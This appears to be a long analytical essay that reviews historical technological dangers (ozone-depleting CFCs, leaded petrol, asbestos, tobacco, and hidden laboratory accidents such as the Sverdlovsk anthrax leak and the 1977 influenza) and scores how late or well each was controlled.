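A coder who judged the difficulty only from documents written by the end of 1984 would have seen the Academy's estimate of 2% to 4% ozone loss, no report of an ozone hole, rising CFC production, and a decade of failed attempts to agree on restrictions beyond spray cans. Industry groups said that the United States had $135 billion of equipment that depended on CFCs. The coder would probably have rated the problem as hard, and perhaps as not worth solving.

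The negotiations that began in earnest in December 1986 also looked difficult. The American delegation proposed cutting CFCs by 95% in stages, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted deep cuts. Newspapers reported that the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred to encourage people to wear hats and sunglasses. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that most observers had thought an agreement impossible.

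Critics who call the problem easy also point out that the hole gave the public something alarming to see in satellite pictures. The hole did raise the pressure, but in September 1987 scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, the weather or the solar cycle had caused it. Researchers were flying aircraft into the hole from southern Chile as the diplomats met. They found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, and announced this two weeks after the signing. The governments had therefore agreed to halve CFC use before they knew what had caused the most visible damage.

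Hindsight exaggerates how easy the problem was, but parts of that impression are accurate. There were already few producers before 1987, and the cost was already low, which puts ozone depletion among the easier of the hard technological risks. It should still be counted as one of them, because excluding it on the grounds that industry found substitutes would treat an effect of the treaty as a condition that existed from the start.

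### The CFC-11 episode

The treaty's most serious known violation came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

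The gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which first showed that the extra gas was coming from the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 than usual also carried other pollutants typical of eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

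In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. They took frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and used weather models to trace where the polluted air had come from. The Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and tightened monitoring. By 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, and scientists expected little delay to the recovery of the ozone layer.

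Optimists can fairly point out that people noticed the cheating, found much of it and stopped it. But the official reports had missed it completely, and it had gone on for about six years before anyone published the evidence. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan could account for only about half of the increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from somewhere else, but there were too few stations to tell.

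That gap remains. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, at their November 2026 meeting, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also discussed a persistent mismatch between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Cheating on CFCs is still easier to detect than violations involving many other dangers, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and last for decades, so a cheat cannot hide them from a scientist with a good instrument in another country.

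### Bromine and luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought luck had played a large part. He estimated that a bromine atom in the stratosphere is about a hundred times as destructive to ozone as a chlorine atom. He said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Since nobody had considered the danger before 1974, he concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky".

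Industry had reasons to prefer chlorine to bromine, including its much lower price, but none of them had anything to do with ozone. The institutions credited with the Montreal Protocol needed 13 years to get from the first warning to a treaty, and almost another decade to end CFC production in rich countries. They had that much time because chlorine destroys ozone slowly.

### Prevented or ended late

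The treaty averted a far larger disaster. Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without any controls. People who list ozone depletion as a danger humanity prevented usually mean something like this.

By the time industrial countries stopped making CFCs, however, the hole had been opening every spring for more than a decade and the layer had thinned over much of the inhabited world. Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in 1996 what this would do to skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe:

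| Controls | Effect on skin cancer |
|---|---|
| None | Four times as common by 2100 |
| The 1987 treaty only | Twice as common by 2100 |
| The 1992 amendments | Almost 10% more common at the peak, around 2060 |

Most of these cancers are not fatal, but doctors already treat millions a year in the United States alone. An increase anywhere near 10% would far exceed a threshold for major harm of 1,000 deaths or serious injuries. Tumours usually appear decades after the exposure, so few of the extra cases had occurred when the controls began, although the emissions had already made many of them unavoidable.

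The ozone case should therefore be scored "ended late". A coder could score it "prevented" only by defining the danger as the loss of most of the ozone layer, which nobody was predicting in 1974. Molina and Rowland warned of a partial loss and more skin cancer, and both happened. "Unresolved" would be too harsh, despite the leaking feedstocks, because countries have ended nearly all the production that caused the damage.

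Optimists can still count the ozone layer as a real success. But between 1974 and 1987 the world had a correct warning and did too little about it, and the ozone layer was resilient enough to survive the delay.

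## Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco

Thomas Midgley's earlier invention, leaded petrol, took much longer to control than CFCs. A chemist warned the American government about it in 1922, and drivers in Algeria could still buy it in 2021. Asbestos and tobacco have similar histories of early warnings, known remedies and long delay. Optimists about AI seldom mention any of the three, and people who find them encouraging usually focus on the outcome rather than the delay. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas century after first*, in the Gulf Times, reports that when Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol, Greenpeace said this showed that the world could phase out other fuels too.

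### How lead got into petrol

In 1921 Midgley was looking for a way to stop engine knock, the premature burning of fuel that limited engine power. At General Motors' laboratory he found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped knock for about a penny a gallon. By 1923 he expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year, according to Kovarik's history of it, *Ethyl* (2005).

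Midgley knew that alcohol also worked. In October 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend containing 30% alcohol, and told his colleagues that it had "tremendous advantages". But alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon. By April 1925, when his company had money invested in lead, he was telling chemists that no other material would do.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. After a chemist warned in 1922 that lead dust would settle along busy streets, the US Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had given the matter "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, treat this as a typical reply to an early warning. Midgley's letter is damaging regardless of who quotes it,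 but Herbert Needleman was not a neutral historian, since he later did a famous study of lead and children and the industry attacked him for it.

In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and had to be restrained. Five died within days. Including deaths at two other plants, Needleman and Gee count at least 11, while Kovarik counts at least 19. Midgley met reporters, poured a liquid over his hands to show that the additive was safe, and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel anyway.

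### Kehoe's rule

At a conference called by the Surgeon General in Washington on 20 May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the industry, answered that the company would stop selling it if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists", but would not stop because of opinions. The principle that a product stays on sale until its critics prove it does harm became known as Kehoe's rule.

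Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why the company could hardly lose under this rule. If leaded petrol was harmless, selling it had been the right decision. If it was harmful, proof would take decades, especially if the producers did most of the research, and until then they would earn money while the public carried the risk.

Kehoe had some grounds for demanding evidence. The dead workers had handled the concentrated additive, nobody had good data on exhaust fumes in the street, and some alarms about technology turn out to be false. A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause slow, less obvious disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service made the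 worse mistake of taking Kehoe's advice and leaving the research to the industry. For the next 40 years, lead producers paid for nearly all of it. They also built Kehoe's laboratory and paid all but a dollar a year of his salary.

### Patterson's measurements

Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that lead was natural in the human body and harmless at ordinary levels. But the people he used for comparison had also been exposed to lead, the farmers through their food and utensils.

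Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California, was measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere. He then applied his clean methods to old layers of Greenland ice, fish from the deep Pacific and ancient mummies. In 1965 he reported that the average American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*. (Needleman and Gee give a figure of about 600 times.) Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Those scientists failed, but Patterson lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry.

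Lead came out of American petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors decided in 1970 to fit to its cars to meet new limits on air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a separate reduction on health grounds in 1973, and the courts upheld it in 1976 after the industry sued. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, which was strong evidence that much of the lead in people's blood had come from petrol.

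Europe's decision also involved luck. In 1983 a public campaign persuaded the British government to ask for lead-free petrol to protect children, just as Germany began to want catalytic converters to protect its forests. In a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, the policy analyst Nigel Haigh calls the timing "pure chance" and asks what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

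The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in the mid-1990s and the European Union in 2005. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), which describes how a partnership of governments, companies and campaigners persuaded them to stop. Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### What lead did to brains and hearts

In 1979 Needleman measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 American children and linked higher levels to a loss of about five IQ points. A loss of that size would change a whole population a great deal, although the industry called it small and a parent would hardly notice it in one child. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If everyone loses five points, the share below 70 rises to 4.8% and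 the share above 130 falls to about 1%.

Researchers estimate the worldwide loss by applying this kind of relationship to the blood-lead levels of each country's children. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead exposure in 2019. It also attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes that year to lead, six times an earlier official estimate.

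Researchers are much less sure about deaths from lead than about harm to children. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate of 0.9 million deaths a year from the 2019 Global Burden of Disease study. WHO's *Exposure to lead* gives 1.5 million for 2021, and its *Lead poisoning* (2026) gives more than 3.5 million for 2023. These increases mostly reflect changes in method, not a sudden rise in poisoning. The latest estimate, from the University of Washington, is based on a study that followed more than 42,000 American adults and related their risk of dying from heart disease to the lead stored in their bones. According to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*, the estimate includes heart damage that lead causes in ways other than raising blood pressure.

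The results for Americans may not carry over to other countries, and people with more lead in their bodies also tend to be poorer. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* answers "Probably, Yes" but concedes that the evidence that lead causes heart disease is weaker than the evidence that it harms children's intelligence. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper by European specialists, is more sceptical, arguing that a well-known estimate of 412,000 American deaths a year was too high because it ignored the steep fall in people's blood lead after the study began.

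None of these totals is for petrol alone, though the Washington researchers blame past petrol use for much of the long-term burden. Even if the lowest estimate is right and petrol caused only a quarter of the deaths, it would have killed more than two million people in a decade.

Lead poisoning has continued since countries stopped using leaded petrol. As many as 815 million children, or one in three, are still affected, according to WHO's *Evidence to action* (2026). Their exposure comes from battery recycling, paint, cookware and old pollution. By January 2024 only 48% of countries had binding controls on lead paint, and WHO is now consulting governments on a global plan.

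### Asbestos and the workers who lived

Asbestos does not burn, and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement, textiles and brakes. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, gave the first known official warning about it in 1898. She reported that the dust injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged under a microscope. She also described survivorship bias, writing that every unhealthy trade had some old workers, "the survivors of their mates", who seemed to thrive on it, and that only proper death statistics could show how many others had not.

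Gee and Greenberg show in *Asbestos* how long people kept making the mistake Deane had described. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers assured him that the dust was harmless, citing the many retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party and overlooking those who had died.

Even the first good study of asbestos workers had survivorship bias, because it examined only people who were still employed. In 1930 two government inspectors reported that a quarter of 363 workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, including 66% of those who had worked in the industry for 20 years or more. Suppose 100 people start work at a factory, 60 later leave because they are ill, and 10 of the remaining 40 are ill too. A survey of the current staff would find that 25% are ill, although 70% of those who started are ill.

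Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities prosecuted just two companies in the next 37 years. Proof that asbestos caused cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that men who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors of their factory had tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa traced 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, to asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste heaps as children.

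Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after exposure to asbestos, so whenever a study found that workers were dying, the companies could say that the victims had breathed the dustier air of earlier decades and that conditions were now safe. Nobody could disprove this for another 20 to 40 years.

Britain banned the last legal kind of asbestos in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the EU over 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the Netherlands' 52,600 expected victims.

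About 70 countries have banned asbestos, but Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine it, and India imports large amounts for cement roofing. World production is a little over one million tonnes a year, down from nearly five million around 1980. The World Health Organization estimates that past and present exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year.

The United States has tried to ban asbestos twice. A federal court threw out most of the 1989 ban in 1991. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type still imported, but gave some chemical plants up to 12 years to stop using it. In June 2025, under a new administration, the agency told a court that it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan a few weeks later, while the industry's lawsuit continued.

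### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

In 1939 the German doctor Franz Müller reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than healthy people to have smoked heavily. Few doctors outside Germany noticed. Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill produced much stronger evidence in 1950. They compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who did not. Only two of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others.

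Sick people might misremember how much they had smoked, so Doll and Hill then asked some 40,000 healthy British doctors about their smoking and followed them over time. By 1954, the doctors who smoked most were already dying of lung cancer at the highest rate. After fifty years, the study showed that lifelong smokers lost about ten years of life on average.

In January 1954 the American tobacco companies responded together by publishing "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research, which they did, while continuing to call for more. An executive explained the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". Critics call this manufactured doubt. A company does not need to show that its product is safe if it can persuade people that the scientists still disagree.

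Ten scientists reviewed the evidence on smoking for the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. The tobacco industry had been allowed to veto any candidate for the panel, but the panel still concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The United States required health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1971. Le Menestrel and Rode describe in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* how the companies later set up research institutions to "keep the debate alive" about second-hand smoke. Millions of pages of internal documents, released after a lawsuit in Minnesota in the 1990s, showed how much the companies had known about nicotine.

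WHO's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005. It commits 183 parties to measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free public places and limits on advertising, and to keeping the tobacco industry out of health policy. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. WHO now estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers. About 1.2 billion people used tobacco in 2024, down from 1.38 billion in 2000. In November 2025 the Maldives began enforcing a permanent ban on selling tobacco to anyone born in 2007 or later.

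### Why producers could delay so long

A few companies earned the profits, while their products harmed millions of people, most of them years later. Producers therefore had much to gain from fighting regulation, but few victims stood to gain much individually from campaigning for it, and most did not know that they were victims. Needleman considered the arguments about children's health "merely a shadow play". He recalled a DuPont employee telling him over wine that the company had decided not to spend $100 million on a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off.

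Producers also had the best access to the evidence. They employed the workers, held their medical records and could afford the studies. Le Menestrel and Rode point out that a company can bias the research without faking results, by paying only for studies likely to favour it. A regulator who counts papers for and against a danger will then see a balanced debate.

Delay often ended when another industry had a financial reason to end it. Oyster growers at Arcachon in France supported restrictions on a toxic boat paint because it threatened their business, and carmakers turned against lead once they needed catalytic converters. General Motors had owned part of the company that made the lead additive, but sold its share in 1962. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are rare, but they took most of their examples from the European Environment Agency's volumes on unheeded warnings.

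### "Managed" after millions of deaths

Optimists can say that societies eventually acted, and that most people's lives improved greatly in the meantime. World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900. Growing wealth and knowledge also helped end the delays, since Patterson needed very precise instruments and Doll needed good death records. UNEP credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

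But little of that progress depended on these products. In American military tests in 1933, petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, and Germany's early cuts in lead seem to have cost its economy very little. Asbestos did save lives in fires. By a 1919 estimate, theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos might have prevented most of those deaths. But by the mid-1990s, cancers caused by asbestos were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone.

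People "managed" leaded petrol only in the sense of "ended late", which means that the harmful activity has nearly stopped, even if people it has already injured are still dying. This label doesn't show how much harm was done before then, so a list of outcomes should also give the death toll. Otherwise a danger that killed 2,000 people counts the same as one that killed millions.

Coders also need a rule for how far an activity must shrink. A simple one is to call a danger ended if the activity has fallen by at least 90% worldwide, unresolved if it has fallen by at least half, and failed if it has fallen by less:

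| Danger | First credible warning | Worldwide fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for cars | 1922 | 100% | Ended late |
| Asbestos | 1898 | About 75% since 1980 | Unresolved |
| Tobacco | 1939 | About 13% fewer users since 2000 | Failed |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and tobacco's score is the most debatable of the three. A more generous coder could call tobacco unresolved because smoking is declining and the treaty is still fairly new. Results also differ greatly between countries. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about one in ten do now, so the United States is much closer to "ended late" than the world as a whole.

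## Laboratory accidents that were hidden or went uncounted

Tobacco companies could dispute what was killing smokers, but they could not hide the deaths. A laboratory accident is easier to hide because few people know about it, their employer keeps the records, and any illness that follows may look natural. Two outbreaks in the 1970s show how a disaster can go unrecorded for years or be recorded as something else.

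### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Anthrax is a disease of grazing animals that people can catch through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed meat from sick animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

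The authorities behaved as if the meat story were true. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials burned any they found at checkpoints on the roads from the south. A local health official named Romanenko spent months seizing and testing meat. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. KGB agents took medical records from his office.

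In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account to scientists in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Their host, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had helped persuade President Nixon to ban research on biological weapons, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The National Security Archive reports that Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible". Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall a more guarded reaction in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, writing that they found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies. Meselson also kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk.

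The story was persuasive partly because much of it was accurate. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. The Soviet death toll was only two below the later count. New cases also kept appearing for about six weeks. Experts then believed that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to develop, so an outbreak that long looked more like the result of people eating contaminated meat than of a single release of spores.

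In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of a committee he had set up soon expressed doubt about the claim.

Meselson's team began work in the city the next month. To replace the records the KGB had taken, they used a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, names on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and victims' relatives. They accepted 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

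They then marked on a map where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. They put most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners and night workers at home. This placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three of the other nine lived there. Five patients from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April.

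Airport records showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that Monday, and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, and estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The same cloud had therefore probably killed both the people and the livestock, whose deaths made the meat story believable.

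Some details are still uncertain. A retired counterintelligence officer said that a technician had forgotten to replace a safety filter. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, heard that about 105 people had died. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that some Russian officials still defend the meat story.

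### The weapons programme behind the accident

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. People often count it among the successes of arms control, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Yet *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) reports that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists to make such weapons. At one site, Omutninsk, a factory made influenza vaccine above ground while researchers worked on plague in guarded facilities below. According to PBS, the programme continued throughout the thirteen years in which outsiders argued about Sverdlovsk.

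The convention has no inspectors. Other countries can measure CFC-11 in the air when a factory leaks it, but a weapons laboratory leaves nothing in the air to measure if its germs don't escape.

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, see a "clear trend away from large states pursuing biological weapons" since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. That may well be right now, but someone could easily have judged the convention a success in 1985 too, and would have missed the largest known biological weapons programme.

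Outsiders learned about Soviet accidents mainly because scientists defected and the state collapsed. Researchers with access to medical records found 423 infections in the American weapons programme between 1943 and 1969. Manheim and Lewis think that other countries' programmes almost certainly had accidents too. Few accidents become known when a government stays in power and keeps its files closed, so the countries with the most recorded accidents may be the ones that disclosed the most.

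### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 scientists in north-eastern China isolated an H1N1 influenza virus of a kind that had stopped circulating in people 20 years earlier. The Soviet Union was the first to report the outbreak to WHO, and the virus then spread around the world. Most people who fell ill were 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to H1N1 before it disappeared and still had some immunity.

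Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass from person to person, so this one would have changed a great deal if it had kept circulating unnoticed since 1950. Rozo and Gronvall found that the protein it uses to attach to cells differed from that of strains collected between 1948 and 1951 in only four of 566 amino acids. The obvious explanation is that somebody had kept the virus in a freezer.

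A few researchers suggested that the virus had been frozen naturally. A 2006 paper reported similar viruses in meltwater from Siberian lakes, but critics showed that the lake virus had come from a laboratory, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026).

That leaves three explanations involving people. Rozo and Gronvall think a deliberate release is unlikely, though they cannot exclude it. In 1978 WHO ruled out a laboratory accident after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. These assurances are weak evidence because they came from the institutions that would have been to blame. A better objection to the laboratory accident explanation is that nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of China almost at once, which is hard to explain by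 one infected technician.

Rozo and Gronvall favour the third explanation, a vaccine trial that went wrong. Both countries had tested live influenza vaccines, which contain a weakened virus, and a plant in Odessa was producing a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Many samples from the outbreak could not grow at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine makers bred into their strains. A leading Chinese virologist told an American colleague that the virus came from trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

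The 1976 swine flu scare at Fort Dix, one of the four alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false, probably renewed interest in H1N1. If Rozo and Gronvall are right, the scare led to an epidemic.

They wrote during a dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and argued that opponents of those experiments were making too much of the 1977 outbreak. The difference between an accident and a failed trial matters in that dispute, but it hardly matters for a list of dangers and how well people controlled them, because either way researchers released a virus that they should have contained.

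The 1977 flu epidemic was mild. Rozo and Gronvall cite a U.S. death rate below 5 per 100,000, compared with about 6 for ordinary seasonal flu. A rate of 5 across the world's population of 4.2 billion would mean about 210,000 deaths. An often-repeated estimate of 700,000 could be closer to the truth if poorer countries suffered more than the United States. Neither figure includes deaths from later seasons, although descendants of the virus kept causing flu until 2009.

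Nobody has identified the institution responsible. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* dates the release to about a year before anyone detected the virus, which makes it hard to trace where the release happened.

### What the surveys count

Manheim and Lewis searched academic papers, news stories, books and government documents for exposures to germs that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They found 71 events between 1975 and 2016, including a few deliberate releases, such as the anthrax letters of 2001.

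Their list depends heavily on who looked for accidents. It has 28 events from 2003 to 2006 but only 19 from the previous 28 years. Research on dangerous germs did expand after the anthrax letters, but a campaign group called the Sunshine Project had also asked American universities for their safety records from those four years, and only some supplied them. The press reported one accident mainly because Boston University had been illegally slow to report it. Laboratory workers there had caught tularemia from what they thought was a harmless strain.

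For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and several accident databases. They found 309 infections of laboratory staff and students, eight of them fatal, and separately counted 16 pathogen escapes. The United States had 238 of the infections and China 11, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in safety. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

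The largest escape was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. A vaccine factory used expired disinfectant, and bacteria drifted out and infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, which causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. Blacksell and colleagues list the escape but leave its victims out of their count of 309. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) includes them, so this leak accounts for about 88% of all the infections it reports. The review *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 2024 and compared research laboratories with clinical ones.

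| Survey | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | 71 exposure events |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 2000–2021 | 309 infections and 16 escapes |
| Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues | 1974–2024 | About 11,900 infections |
| Dhawan and colleagues (2025) | 2000–2024 | 712 infections |
| Dhawan and colleagues (2026) | 1901–2024 | 70 leaks, 29 with deaths |

Reviewers who search differently find different accidents, which suggests that they all miss some. The rise from 309 infections to 712 therefore does not mean that laboratories became twice as dangerous in three years.

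Some escapes go uncounted without anyone hiding them. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* describes close relatives of a common laboratory strain in rivers, vegetables and human patients. The researchers inferred from the genomes that the strain had escaped several times.

### Estimating what the lists miss

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the full total, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose newspapers report 40 accidents, a survey of laboratory workers finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The newspapers caught 10 of the survey's 30, or a third. If they also caught a third of all accidents, the total is 120. In general,

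total ≈ (first list × second list) / number on both lists.

The two lists together contain only 60 different accidents, so half of the 120 are on neither.

Manheim and Lewis report that Belgium's public record contained three laboratory infections. An anonymous survey covering about five years found another 74 to 95, including at least 19 with more dangerous germs such as tuberculosis and rabies. On those numbers, the public record held 3% or 4% of the infections. If the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found were the same share of the world total, that total would be between about 7,900 and 10,100.

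That range is only an illustration. It rests on three Belgian cases, and a fourth would have lowered it by about a quarter. More than a third of the 309 infections came from a single salmonella outbreak that American officials had investigated across 38 states, and few accidents get that much attention. The method also assumes that an accident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Accidents that everyone involved keeps secret appear on neither list, which makes the estimate too low.

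Another comparison by Manheim and Lewis makes the undercount look larger than it is. They note that a review of papers in PubMed found only three of their 71 events. But that review covered American workplaces from 2006 to 2015, and only about two dozen of the events fit that description.

Under-reporting also makes accidents look deadlier than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 mild accidents and 10 serious ones, and the public learns of 3% of the mild ones and 80% of the serious ones. The public record then contains 30 mild accidents and 8 serious ones, so about one in five recorded accidents is serious, although the true share is about one in a hundred. People who use lists of known accidents to show how dangerous laboratories are should allow for this, just as optimists should allow for the missing accidents.

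### Evidence that laboratories have become safer

Most laboratory accidents harm nobody. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of possible releases from American laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. More than 10,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous germs, so there were between one and two infections a year per 10,000 workers.

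Canada requires licensed laboratories to report every exposure. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 incidents across 1,052 licences. These incidents affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) reports nine infections in that period.

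The Belgian survey implies at least 15 infections a year, ten times the Canadian number, in a country with less than a third of Canada's population. The Canadian system leaves out unlicensed laboratories and accidents with patients' samples, which explains some of the gap. Canadian laboratories may also be safer, or workers may report infections anonymously that they would not report to a regulator.

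Laboratory practice has improved. Scientists used to suck up liquids with their mouths, which caused 16 of the 23 typhoid infections with a known cause in one early study. The American weapons programme had about 16 infections a year between 1943 and 1969, while laboratories across the whole country reported about a tenth as many a year from 2004 to 2010. Laboratories may have chosen not to report some infections, but the fall is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

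People have also stopped some escapes before they spread widely. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, a severe lung disease that had killed hundreds of people the year before. The outbreak infected 11 people and killed one researcher's mother, but health officials traced more than 700 contacts and ended it.

### How to score laboratory accidents

A few large escapes cause most of the harm from laboratory accidents, and there is no clear sign that these have become rarer. Besides the 1977 influenza and Lanzhou, a possible example is a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease carried by mosquitoes, that many investigators blame on a laboratory. It infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. A generous coder could still score laboratory accidents "ended late" because infections fell tenfold, but as with nuclear war,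 a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the danger is under control.

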